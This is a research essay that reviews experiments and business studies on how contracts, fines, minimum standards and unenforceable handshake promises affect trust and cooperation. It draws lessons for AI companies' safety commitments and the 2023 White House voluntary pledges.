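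Two features of the design limit what we can learn from it about formal clauses. First, Bartling and colleagues count track records as a form of enforcement, but a track record is not an enforceable clause and is closer to what makes a relational contract possible. Second, the only enforceable clause was the binding price. When it was used by itself, only trusting buyers gained, and part of their gain was temporary.

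The clause also bound the buyer, while the seller's effort stayed voluntary. A buyer who received good quality could not credit it to the contract, so the problem that Malhotra and Murnighan identified did not arise. An AI agreement could copy this arrangement. For instance, a government might bind itself to keep a developer's test results confidential and let the developer decide how much to share beyond the legal minimum. Officials would then learn something from what the developer chose to share.

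Bartling and colleagues also ran low-trust markets in which every buyer could see every seller's results, not just those of sellers they had dealt with. They found that enforcement this strong could replace trust, so trust and enforcement are complements only up to a point.

### Handshake terms

Kessler and Leider (2012), in *Norms and Contracting*, tested terms with no penalty at all. Their subjects played each round with a new, anonymous partner, so reputation could not explain good behaviour. Before choosing an action, the pair could agree to an enforceable minimum, to an unenforceable "handshake" promise to do what was best for both, or to both terms together. Kessler and Leider used four games:

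- In the additive public goods game, each player's contribution helped both players equally but cost the contributor more with each step.
- In the multiplicative public goods game, a contribution was worth more if the partner also contributed a lot.
- In the double dictator game, each unit that a player gave up cost that player 2 and gave the partner 6.
- In the Bertrand game, both players named a price. The lower price won the whole sale, and equal prices split it.

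The table shows how much each term changed the average action in their main sessions. Higher actions were better for the pair.

| Game | Selfish action | Best action for the pair | Enforceable minimum | Effect of minimum alone | Effect of handshake alone | Effect of adding the minimum to a handshake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | 10 | 6 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.7 |
| Multiplicative | 0 | 6 | 2 | +0.4 | +1.3 | No clear effect |
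| Double dictator | 0 | 10 | 1 | +0.7 | +1.6 | No clear effect |
| Bertrand | 0 to 2 | 100 | 10 | −4.5 (weak evidence) | +26.9 | −5.0 |

In Kessler and Leider's experiment, the best contract in every game included a handshake. They asked subjects which contracts they wanted, drew at random which one would be available, and compared people who had asked for all three contracts, so the result is not due to kinder people choosing handshakes.

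A handshake worked partly by making people more optimistic about their partner. But 30% to 40% of its effect remained after Kessler and Leider accounted for those expectations, which suggests that people dislike breaking their word. In each game, between 9% and 20% of subjects asked for handshakes less often over time, even though they earned less without them. Kessler and Leider suspect that these people did not want to make a promise they expected to break. AI companies that drop a pledge before breaching it may have a similar motive, though they could also be following legal advice.

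The enforceable minimum helped most when many subjects would otherwise have fallen below it. In the double dictator game, raising it from 1 to 3 made the combined contract more effective. In the Bertrand game, where most subjects already aimed far higher, they seem to have treated the minimum as a safe price to settle on. With a handshake, 0.8% of subjects chose a price of 10 or less, but 5.2% chose exactly 10 when the contract added a minimum of 10. Raising the minimum to 30 further lowered average prices under the combined contract.

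The Bertrand game resembles competition between AI developers in that a player who holds out can lose everything to one who undercuts. If a law set a low minimum for safety testing, nervous competitors might do only that minimum. But the evidence for this is weak, because the harm in the Bertrand game was small and was no longer statistically clear in sessions where one player chose the contract for both.

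These handshakes were precise and unenforceable, so the results support pledges that state clearly what a company will do, even without a penalty. They lend less support to vague pledges such as "a human-centred approach", because a company can hardly feel bound by a standard it cannot identify. Kessler and Leider did not test vague promises, so this point about vague pledges is an inference from their explanation.

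Buyers in the Zurich markets promised exact prices and then ignored them, so precision was not enough to make them keep their promises. The most obvious difference is that Kessler and Leider's players made the same promise to each other, while the Zurich buyers made one-sided promises to attract sellers. A company's public safety framework is more like the buyers' offers, since it can attract customers and reassure regulators without anyone promising anything in return. A mutual pledge between two developers is more like the promise Kessler and Leider's players made.

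### Why the results differ

Malhotra and Murnighan's main result concerns trust after a contract is removed, whereas Bartling and colleagues and Kessler and Leider mostly measured cooperation while the terms were in force. A clause could easily improve conduct while it applies and still leave the parties knowing little about each other when it ends. Kessler and Leider did look for lasting damage and found that people who had played more rounds with an enforceable minimum behaved no worse later. But their subjects met a new partner every round, so they formed no relationships that the minimum could have damaged.

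The experiments also differed in what the contract left open. In Malhotra and Murnighan's game, the partner made one decision, and the contract could cover it completely. In the Zurich markets and in Kessler and Leider's games, people could always do more than the enforceable terms required, so generosity was still visible. AI safety more closely resembles this second group, although outsiders might not notice a developer's extra effort.

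Kessler and Leider also applied the terms equally to both sides, whereas in earlier experiments on fines and controls, one person usually restricted another. They think this difference may explain why they found so little crowding out. It did not seem to matter whether both players had agreed to the contract, since handshakes still worked when one player chose the terms for both.

That result is in tension with *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of the experimental literature. It concludes that rules imposed from outside or by a single player tend to reduce people's motivation to trust, while rules that people adopt by vote tend to increase cooperation. Both findings could hold if people resent unequal treatment more than they resent having no say. If so, a rule that applied to every leading developer would damage goodwill less than one aimed at a single company.

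Partial enforcement performed poorly in more than one experiment. *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006) compared non-binding contracts with contracts that bound only some players. Standard theory predicted no trade with the non-binding contracts and full trade with the others, but people traded more when the contracts were non-binding. This agrees with Bohnet and colleagues' finding on intermediate enforcement, although the two experiments used different games.

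As of December 2026, no outside team appears to have repeated any of the four experiments exactly. In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Kuwabara places the experiments by Malhotra and Murnighan and by Bohnet and colleagues in a growing body of research on enforcement that backfires, but most of that research uses related designs and does not repeat the originals. Kessler and Leider's later sessions, with 132 new subjects, confirmed that handshakes work in two of their games. *The Economic Journal* checked that Bartling and colleagues' data and code reproduce their published results, which guards against errors in the analysis but does not test the findings again.

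Malhotra and Murnighan's experiment would be the most useful one to repeat, but with a random draw ending the contract. Players could not then blame their partner for rejecting it, so a fall in trust to well below 86% would be much stronger evidence that the contract itself had reduced trust.

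## Experiments on fines, penalties and minimum requirements

A fine or minimum standard usually comes from an employer, investor, regulator or someone else with power over the people it binds. Those people may see a fine as a price, a threat as a sign of greed, or a minimum as all that anyone expects of them. Each interpretation could reduce voluntary effort, and each is associated with a well-known experiment. Later work suggests that these effects occur in some settings but depend heavily on how the penalty is designed.

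### A fine that increased lateness

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four o'clock, and if a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract specified no consequence for lateness. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

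The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week, calculated from the study's weekly counts.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine period (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

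Lateness more than doubled at the centres with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended.

The best-known explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant to parents. Before the fine, they saw the waiting teacher as doing them a favour, which they should not abuse. Once waiting had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they wanted. The price was also reasonable, since a babysitter in Haifa charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and a parent who came half an hour late paid roughly that rate.

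This explanation does not easily account for the last four weeks, when waiting was free again and parents should have gone back to treating it as a favour but apparently did not. Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity".

Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation based on what parents learned from the fine rather than on morality. Before the fine, parents did not know how the centre would treat someone who was often late, and it might even have expelled the child. When the centre responded with a small fine, parents could infer that it was unlikely to do anything worse, and they still believed this after the fine ended. The gradual rise in lateness fits this explanation, since parents might have tested a little further each week how much lateness the centre would tolerate. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot tell from their data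 which explanation is right.

For AI pledges, the two explanations suggest different remedies. If a fine makes managers feel that they have paid for the right to break a promise, the government needs to preserve their sense of obligation. If managers instead learn from the fine that the government will do nothing worse, keeping a more serious penalty available would help. A company that fears losing its licence or its public contracts might be more careful than one that expects only a small fine.

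*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports more direct evidence for the price explanation. Participants were paid in advance to do a task. Anyone who did not do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some contracts had no fine, some a low fine, and some a fine in proportion to the extra work, paid to the partner. Average performance was the same under all three.

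But the average combined two opposite effects, since the fines made selfish people perform better and people who cared about others perform worse. When the money went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the task. They could no longer see the fine as payment to the partner for the extra work. A fine in an AI agreement might therefore damage goodwill less if it went to a public body instead of the other party.

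Other evidence is less favourable to the price explanation. In online survey experiments reported in 2020, people who read about a day-care fine said they would be late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. A fine for under-reporting income had a similar effect. Respondents showed very little sign of losing their social motives. A survey cannot overturn a field experiment, because people may not know how they would behave after weeks of paying small fines. Still, the Haifa result comes from only six centres with a fine, all in one part of one city, so it would be unwise to expect it everywhere.

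Thinking of a penalty as a price is not always harmful. In one public goods game, small penalties increased cooperation only briefly when the organisers presented them as a guide to good behaviour, but for longer when they presented them as a simple change in price. People who already see a choice as a business decision may feel little obligation for a price to destroy. This may be true of some AI companies' decisions about release dates, but probably not of an engineer's decision to report a concern.

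### Threats that look selfish

A penalty can also reveal something about the person who threatens it. Fehr and Rockenbach tested this with students at the University of Bonn in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003). An investor and a trustee each started with 10 money units. The investor could send some or all of theirs to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled that amount. The investor also named an amount they wanted back, but the trustee could return any amount or nothing. Each pair played once and anonymously.

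In one version, the investor had no way to punish the trustee. In the other, the investor could choose whether to threaten the trustee with a fine of 4 units for returning less than the requested amount. The trustee knew what the investor had chosen.

| | No fine available | Investor threatened a fine | Investor declined to threaten one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
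| Share of the tripled money returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's average final payoff | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Number of pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |

Investors who threatened a fine ended up with less than the 10 units they would have kept by sending nothing. A third of the trustees who faced the threat returned nothing, while every trustee whose investor chose not to threaten a fine returned something.

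Investors who made no threat also sent more money, which could explain part of the difference. After Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the amounts sent and requested, the threat still reduced the return by about 4.6 units. But the size of the effect is uncertain because investors chose whether to make the threat, and only 15 declined. The main patterns reappeared in a second experiment with 50 new pairs.

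The threat did the most harm when the investor was greedy. Returning two-thirds of the tripled money left both players with the same amount. When investors asked for no more than that, trustees returned 35% under the threat and 43% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When investors asked for more than two-thirds, trustees returned 22% under the threat and 60% without it. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people resent a penalty when someone uses it to gain an unfair advantage.

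Trustees were also more generous to an investor who had given up the chance to threaten a fine than to one who had never had it. If this applies outside the laboratory, a government that visibly chose not to use a power to fine could earn some goodwill that a government without the power could not.

In the second experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach showed investors how trustees had responded to threats in the first. About two-thirds still chose the threat, the same proportion as in the first experiment. Fehr and Rockenbach think these investors wanted to punish cheats even at a cost to themselves. Public support for a penalty is therefore weak evidence that the penalty will improve behaviour.

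In the Bonn experiment, the greedy investors made different demands from the others and also appeared to have different motives. Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue separated these two factors in *The motive matters* (2024) by giving the person who faced the penalty identical outcomes in two settings. In one, the penalty could benefit the person who set it, and in the other it could benefit a third party. The penalty was more likely to backfire when it could benefit the person who set it. Muñoz Herrera and Nikiforakis found in *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* that people were also more likely to retaliate after a punishment when they could suspect the punisher of a hidden motive.

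People have some reason to be suspicious of those who impose penalties. In *Justification and Legitimate Punishment* (Xiao and Tan, 2014), a third party saw whether a player had lied and then decided whether to punish that player. When third parties could profit from punishing, most of them punished honest players too. Requiring them to explain their decisions led more of them to punish only the liars.

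These results point to a problem with safety agreements that rivals enforce against each other. A company that accuses a competitor of a breach may gain customers if the competitor has to delay a model, so the competitor could dismiss even a justified accusation as a commercial tactic. An accusation from an independent enforcer that had nothing to gain and had to publish its reasons would be harder to dismiss.

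### Minimums that lower effort

A rule can reduce effort even if it carries no fine. In the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), a "principal" benefited from the work of an "agent". Before the agent decided how much to do, the principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum. Standard theory predicts that a minimum can only help the principal, because a selfish agent would otherwise do as little as possible. Most of the agents who did less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

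A minimum can also reduce effort by suggesting that the principal does not expect much. Even an agent who does not feel insulted may then do only the minimum, because that is enough to avoid disappointing the principal. The agents' comments fit distrust better, but low expectations better fit the players in Kessler and Leider's price-setting game who settled on exactly the enforceable minimum. Explaining why the rule is needed or applying it to everyone may help if the problem is distrust, while the rule-maker could set a higher minimum or state clearly that it expects more if the problem is low expectations.

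A minimum that discourages most people can still raise average effort, because it forces the least cooperative people to do more. Suppose that six AI companies would each voluntarily spend 20 days testing a new model and four would spend none, for an average of 12 days. A legal minimum then annoys the six careful companies, and they cut their testing to 15 days whether the minimum is 5 days or 10. The average falls to 11 days with a 5-day minimum and rises to 13 with a 10-day minimum, and the break-even point is 7.5 days. These numbers are invented, but Falk and Kosfeld also found that the principal's gain or loss from control did not move steadily in one direction as the minimum rose.

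However, the average may not be the best measure of safety. If any of the ten companies could cause a disaster, getting the four careless ones to do some testing might be worth a lower average. But if most of the danger comes from the most advanced models, and the careful companies build them, the same minimum could make everyone less safe.

FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of Falk and Kosfeld's study and rates its outcome as mixed. In that replication, published in 2012, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs. But control can still bring an overall benefit, as it did in most of Kessler and Leider's games.

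A later experiment supported Kessler and Leider's view that a minimum does less harm when it applies to both sides. It reproduced Falk and Kosfeld's result among pairs who had an informal agreement, but the harm disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. An access agreement between an AI company and an outside evaluator could bind both sides by setting deadlines for the company to provide a model and for the evaluator to share its findings with the company.

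### A fine that parents helped to design

A fine for parents who picked up their children late seems to have worked in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, unlike at the centres in Haifa. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at the town's 32 after-school centres fell by about 40%, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the town introduced the fine at the start of 2013.

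The French scheme differed from the Israeli one in several ways:

- **Size.** Parents paid for each quarter of an hour, at a rate from €1 for the poorest families to €10 for the richest. An hour's delay could therefore cost €40. While planning the scheme, the working group discussed making lateness more expensive than a babysitter.
- **A worse threat.** The town could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late. It did not say exactly when it would do so, which meant that parents could not assume that a fine was the worst that could happen.
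- **Participation.** The scheme began with a request from some parents. A working group that included parents, staff and councillors spent a year designing it, and the town council approved it by 34 votes to 3, with 7 abstentions.
- **Justification.** The town told parents how lateness affected the staff, who had families of their own, and said little about the cost to its budget.

The evidence is weaker than in Haifa because the town introduced the fine everywhere at once, leaving no centres for comparison. The 2012 estimate also relies on complete records from only 11 centres. At those 11, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013. They fell at seven centres, rose at three and stayed the same at one. Staff may have recorded fewer of the delays in 2012, when no fines depended on the records. If so, the true fall was larger. The average delay shortened only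 slightly, from 14 minutes to about 13.

The town changed so many things together that nobody can say which mattered most. The size of the fine is a plausible candidate, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In a related experiment, they found that people who earned 0.10 shekels for each correct answer on an intelligence test did worse than people who earned nothing extra. A very small incentive may change how people see a task without giving them much reason to do it. In *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine rose or when they were more likely to be caught.

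Participation could have helped in two ways. Deschamps and Pénin suggest that parents felt more bound by a rule that they or their representatives had accepted. Other parents' support for the fine also showed that they meant to be punctual, and people follow a norm more readily if they expect others to. Both ideas fit what *Trust and the Law* concludes about rules adopted by vote. But only a few parents joined the working group and none voted on the fine directly, so the French case is weak evidence about voting.

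It is also unclear how far this applies to AI companies. The parents who asked for the fine in Asnières were probably punctual ones annoyed with the latecomers. If the companies most likely to break a rule help to write it, they may argue for a penalty too small to deter them, like the fine in Haifa. A closer parallel to Asnières would be careful developers asking for a penalty that applied to the whole industry.

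## Evidence from contracts between companies

Most of the experiments on trust and penalties tested individuals, who often played for small sums with partners they never met. Companies know whom they are dealing with, employ lawyers and can lose a great deal, so their contracts are a useful check on the laboratory results. But companies choose their own partners and terms, which makes it much harder to tell what a contract caused.

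### Businesses that rarely used their contracts

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 businesspeople and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. He separated two elements of contract, careful planning and the use of legal sanctions, which roughly correspond to precision and enforceability.

The companies nearly always agreed on what the seller would deliver and at what price, but they gave less thought to what would happen if something went wrong, and least of all to whether a court would enforce the deal. Seven interviewees said their firms regularly used a type of supply contract that was probably unenforceable in Wisconsin, and none of them thought this mattered. A packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from four years and found that 60% to 75% lacked agreed terms or a binding contract.

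The two sides usually negotiated disputes as if the contract did not exist. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellations expected that they could cancel an order if they covered the seller's major expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. One agent said that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again.

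Some interviewees objected to detailed contracts because they felt such contracts show a lack of trust and lead a partner to do only what the text requires. Others worried more about having to meet their own obligations exactly as written. An AI company might prefer loose wording for either reason, but only the first is about protecting trust.

Contracts still had some influence. A company's legal position could affect a negotiation even if nobody mentioned it, because claiming a right is different from asking a favour. People also turned to contracts when there was no relationship left to protect. Car dealers often sued manufacturers that had ended their franchises, since they had already lost the future business that would normally have deterred them from suing.

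Macaulay called these findings tentative and warned that the sample could be biased. But Hadfield and Bozovic (2012), in *Scaffolding*, later found much the same reliance on reputation and repeat business. Companies in highly innovative industries also avoided the courts but, unlike other companies, they made substantial use of formal documents and legal advice to plan and manage their relationships.

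Hadfield and Bozovic's explanation is that partners doing something new may not agree on what counts as a breach. A written contract, and lawyers' established ways of reading one, give them a shared way to decide. The partners can then punish a breach themselves, for example by ending the relationship. If this is right, a formal clause can strengthen a relational contract even when nobody intends to sue. AI developers are more like these innovative companies than like Macaulay's manufacturers, because many standards for safe conduct are still unsettled.

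### Whether detailed contracts and trust go together

Poppo and Zenger surveyed senior managers about how their companies bought information services. When a contract was tailored more closely to the deal, the companies also tended to rely more on trust, share more information and work together more. Poppo and Zenger link this combination to better performance.

Zenger explained the result in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. Writing down whatever can be written down reduces how much trust a partner needs, which makes it easier to trust the other side on the rest. Zenger added that managers who say contracts don't matter are speaking from well-established relationships, where the contract may have been vital at the start.

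Zenger also credits contracts with making it less painful to leave one partner and start again with another. In the relational-contract model, an easier exit can weaken a promise by improving what a party gets if the relationship ends. The two views are compatible because they concern different goals. A buyer of computer services gains from being able to switch to a better supplier, but a government that relies on a developer's safety promise may not want the developer to be able to leave easily.

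The survey cannot show that contracts created the trust. Partners who already trusted each other may have put more work into their contracts, or a large purchase may have led managers to take more care over both. A manager who is pleased with a supplier may also describe everything about the relationship favourably. CIOIndex's *Are Contracts a Substitute for Supplier Relationship Management?* quotes Poppo and Zenger calling for research that follows relationships over time and measures contractual clauses more precisely. Knowing that a contract was customised does not tell us whether its special terms were penalties or meeting schedules.

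In *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, Ryall and Sampson (2009) avoided part of this problem by reading and coding the terms of 52 agreements to develop technology jointly in telecommunications and microelectronics. Companies that frequently made such deals wrote more detailed contracts and were more likely to include penalties. This is some evidence against the idea that regular partners regard penalties as an insult.

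However, the pattern held whether a company's frequent deals were with the same partner or with different ones. Trust in a particular partner cannot explain the second case. Companies may have learned from experience which terms they needed. Ryall and Sampson also measured what companies wrote in their contracts, not how well they cooperated afterwards.

The broadest evidence comes from *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015), which combined 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. Relationships that made more use of contracts tended to have more trust and stronger cooperative norms. Together, contracts, trust and norms were associated with greater satisfaction, better performance and less opportunism.

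This pattern would be surprising if contracts usually destroyed trust. But combining surveys does not remove their shared weaknesses. The results also varied with the legal and social environment, the type and length of the relationship, and how researchers measured contracts.

Cao and Lumineau regard their results as strong evidence that contracts and trust are complements. That conclusion requires more than a finding that both help. As an invented example, suppose clients rate a supplier 4 out of 10 when they have neither a detailed contract nor trust, 6 with the contract alone and 7 with trust alone. If the two benefits add up, clients with both will rate the supplier 9. Contracts and trust are complements only if the rating is higher than 9. If it is 8, adding either one still helps, but less when the other is already present, which makes them partial substitutes.

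Rai, Keil and colleagues (2012), in *Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing*, studied 335 outsourcing ventures. Relational factors explained more of the clients' satisfaction than contractual factors did, and some relational and contractual factors acted as substitutes for each other. If the same holds for AI pledges, a detailed clause would add most where trust is low, but this would not imply that the clause does harm where trust is high.

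### When a long contract and a close relationship conflict

In *Ambiguous Adaptation*, Møller Larsen and Lyngsie (2017) report a case where combining long contracts with investment in relationships seemed harmful. They used survey data from 170 companies that provide services such as software and call centres to foreign and domestic clients. Providers with longer contracts had fewer deals end early, as did providers that invested more in client relationships. But among providers that already had long contracts, those that invested more in relationships had more deals end early.

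Their explanation draws on work by the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore, who see a contract as a reference point that each side uses to judge what it is entitled to. A close relationship also creates expectations, which may differ from the contract's terms. If a supplier's labour costs rise unexpectedly, the supplier may expect a friendly client to share the extra cost, while the client points to the price clause. Each then believes the other is behaving badly.

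A developer and a government could have the same problem. After years of informal cooperation, the developer might expect officials to overlook a missed deadline during an emergency, and officials might expect the developer to delay a release that the agreement permits. They could reduce the risk by stating in advance which matters the agreement settles and which they will discuss as they arise.

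The evidence for this effect is suggestive at best. Møller Larsen and Lyngsie measured contracts by how long they lasted, but a ten-year contract can be vague. They measured investment in relationships by counting the methods a provider listed, so two kinds of review meeting counted for more than a senior executive assigned to the client. They also had only averages for each type of service a provider sold, so they could not see whether the deals that ended early were the ones with both a long contract and a close relationship.

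First contracts also rarely ended early (about 4% on average), and some early endings may have been sensible. By Zenger's reasoning, a company that leaves a poor partner for a better one has not necessarily failed.

### Control clauses and coordination clauses

Imbert observes in *Contractual Effects on Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* that some research attributes effects on trust to the mere existence of a contract, while more recent work examines its contents. Lumineau (2017) takes the second approach in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* and distinguishes control clauses from coordination clauses. Control clauses limit, monitor or penalise a party to prevent misconduct. Coordination clauses set out roles, information flows and procedures so that the parties can work together.

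Lumineau also treats trust and distrust as separate attitudes, not opposite ends of one scale. A company can trust a partner's engineers and still distrust its sales department. Trust encourages people to share information but may lead them to miss warning signs, while distrust can produce healthy vigilance or paranoia. Both can come from deliberate calculation or from instinct, and Lumineau expects clauses to affect the two differently.

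| | Expected effect on trust | Expected effect on distrust | Danger of relying on it too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control clause | Strengthens calculated trust by making the partner more predictable; weakens instinctive trust by suggesting suspicion | Encourages useful vigilance; may also confirm a prejudice | Constant policing, rigidity and resentment |
| Coordination clause | Strengthens both kinds, because the partners communicate more and understand each other better | Prevents misunderstandings that look like bad faith | Partners accept what they hear too readily |

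Control clauses can, for example, give a company the right to audit its partner regularly and penalise violations. Lumineau cites an alliance in the animated film industry in which a strong focus on penalties made the partners sceptical and rigid. But detailed controls may sometimes reduce scepticism. If two companies distrust each other because their home countries are hostile to each other, thorough and objective checks can replace prejudice with facts. For this reason, controls might help AI agreements between rival countries.

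Lumineau gives an example of a coordination clause in which a global bank's contract with a technology supplier required weekly calls. The two sides later chose to add more calls. This is the reverse of crowding out, since the formal clause led to cooperation it did not require. An AI company and a government testing body could start the same way, with a fixed weekly call between their technical staff.

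Lumineau's article is theoretical, but Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) had already tested part of the idea in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, using a European law firm's files on 102 disputes between buyers and suppliers. Malhotra had also co-written the 2002 experiment in which trust fell after players lost a binding contract.

Malhotra and Lumineau counted the control and coordination clauses in each contract. The control clauses covered confidentiality, the later use of secrets, termination and lawsuits. The coordination clauses required regular written reports and prompt written notice of any departure from the agreement. They then read 2,293 messages from the disputes for signs that each side trusted the other's goodwill or competence, and that both wanted to continue working together.

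More control clauses went with more trust in the partner's competence but less in its goodwill. Overall, they made the companies less likely to want to continue working together. Coordination clauses went with more trust in competence and made continuing more likely. Malhotra and Lumineau use a case from other researchers to illustrate how this can happen. HW Inc. was frustrated that its software supplier, Softstar, took so long over apparently minor changes. The companies added a section on the system's architecture to their next contract, which helped HW Inc. see why a late hardware change caused so much work.

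Companies that are suspicious of each other may write more control clauses, which would produce the same pattern even if the clauses did no damage. Malhotra and Lumineau accounted for the companies' past dealings, and their results held when they excluded pairs that had worked together before. But companies with no shared history may still have been suspicious of each other. Every pair in the sample had also been in a legal dispute, so the sample can't be used to tell how many disputes the control clauses prevented.

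Control and coordination clauses can also be hard to tell apart. Malhotra and Lumineau left the right to audit a partner's records out of their main analysis because legal experts told them it did not clearly serve coordination. Lumineau's later article treats audits as control. A duty to report AI incidents resembles the notice clause that Malhotra and Lumineau counted as coordination, but companies would probably experience it as control if every report led to a fine. A regulator that mainly wants to learn about incidents could penalise only late or false reports.

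### Two designs that combine formal and informal terms

In *Braiding*, Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010) describe contracts between companies that want to invent something together but cannot specify the result in advance. The formal part of a "braided" contract requires the partners to exchange information about the project's progress and prospects, but does not necessarily oblige either side to buy or sell anything. Through these exchanges, each partner learns how capable the other is and how it responds to surprises. They then work out the rest informally.

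A developer and a government could use this design to study whether a new model helps people carry out cyberattacks. Their contract might set dates for sharing test results and name the people who must discuss any alarming finding. It would leave open whether to release the model. The developer could face a penalty for hiding a result, but not for disagreeing about what it means. The most important conduct would remain voluntary, so officials could still learn from it.

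Gilson and colleagues want courts to protect the exchange of information with mild sanctions, without forcing the partners to complete a project. In the experiment by Bohnet and colleagues, intermediate enforcement reassured people without deterring cheats. Mild sanctions seem less risky in a braided contract because it gives partners information about each other, which honest players in that experiment needed to do well. But the sanction still has to be large enough to make hiding a bad result unattractive, and a developer with a valuable model nearly ready for release could have a strong incentive to hide one.

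The case for braiding depends on court decisions and on examples, including a research agreement between the drug companies Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb. These show that companies use such contracts, but not that similar partnerships would have done worse with other terms.

The second design, a formal relational contract, goes further by making the norms of the relationship legally binding. *Unpacking Relational Contracting* (2016) describes it as a highly collaborative arrangement whose written terms include social norms and a process for governing the relationship jointly. For example, partners might promise to be honest with each other and set up a joint committee to apply that promise to new problems. Hart has since developed the approach with the lawyer David Frydlinger.

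Putting the norms in the contract could help with the conflict that Møller Larsen and Lyngsie describe, because the partners would have one reference point instead of two. However, a broad norm can be enforceable without being precise. A developer that had promised "honesty" might not learn until after a lawsuit whether it had to disclose an ambiguous test result. For the design to work well, a joint committee would have to settle such questions early. The enforceable duties in braiding concern information, and these are usually easier to specify.

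### How far the findings carry over to AI companies

The Wisconsin manufacturers Macaulay studied could manage without detailed contracts partly because they could test what they bought, for example by measuring a machine part to see whether it fit. Outsiders cannot easily measure how hard an AI company looked for dangers, and a model may behave well in tests and badly later. An AI company that neglects safety may also keep a good reputation for years if nothing goes visibly wrong, whereas a supplier's reputation suffers when its parts fail. Clauses that make conduct visible therefore matter more for AI than they did for those manufacturers.

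The manufacturers also limited their losses by taking out insurance, or by ordering the same part from two suppliers so that one failure would not stop the assembly line. Macaulay expected companies to want detailed and enforceable terms when a failure could cause serious injury, such as when airlines buy aircraft. The same reasoning favours enforceable clauses for the most dangerous AI systems, because the threat of losing future business is of little use if the first serious breach causes irreversible harm.

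Most of the research on companies measures satisfaction, performance or whether a relationship survives. These studies would record a small loss of goodwill but not a disaster that a clause had prevented.

AI safety commitments also differ from these contracts in who suffers from a breach. In most of these studies, the victim is the other company, which can complain, withhold payment or leave. The public can't respond in these ways to a safety failure that an AI developer keeps secret. Two companies might even be very satisfied with a relationship in which neither asks awkward questions about safety. Macaulay's interviewees valued flexibility, such as a seller letting a buyer cancel an order, but in that case the seller bears the cost. If a developer and its customer agree to relax a safety test, other people bear much of the risk.

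One of Macaulay's cases does involve harm to third parties. Workers employed by a utility's suppliers were sometimes injured on its property and sued it. After many lawsuits, the utility began to plan its purchases carefully with a lawyer. The workers influenced the contracts because they could sue, even though they had no part in the negotiations. But the utility used the contracts to shift liability to its suppliers, which does not by itself prevent injuries. An AI developer facing lawsuits might similarly shift liability to its customers, so a clause meant to protect the public would have to specify safety measures as well as who pays.

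The studies of students and of companies have opposite weaknesses, so a result that appears in both deserves more confidence. Clear terms without a penalty did well in Kessler and Leider's handshake experiment, and coordination clauses did well in the legal disputes. The evidence on penalties is less consistent. Threats of fines reduced generosity in some experiments, but companies that made frequent technology deals were more likely to include penalties. Companies may regard a negotiated penalty as routine, whereas a student may take a stranger's threat personally. If so, the laboratory results would be a better guide to fines that a regulator imposes suddenly on one company than to terms that an industry has negotiated.

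People within a company also want different things, which experiments on individuals cannot capture. Macaulay found that sales departments generally opposed detailed contracts, while financial controllers tended to favour them. A sales manager could also use a contract to win an internal argument, because engineers found it hard to refuse something the company had already promised a customer. Safety staff at an AI company could use a precise public commitment in the same way if product managers wanted to skip a test.

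## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments on AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government. Much of the wording was loose and nobody monitored compliance, so the case gives a rough idea of what companies do when compliance depends almost entirely on informal trust.

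The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The other four commitments were to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

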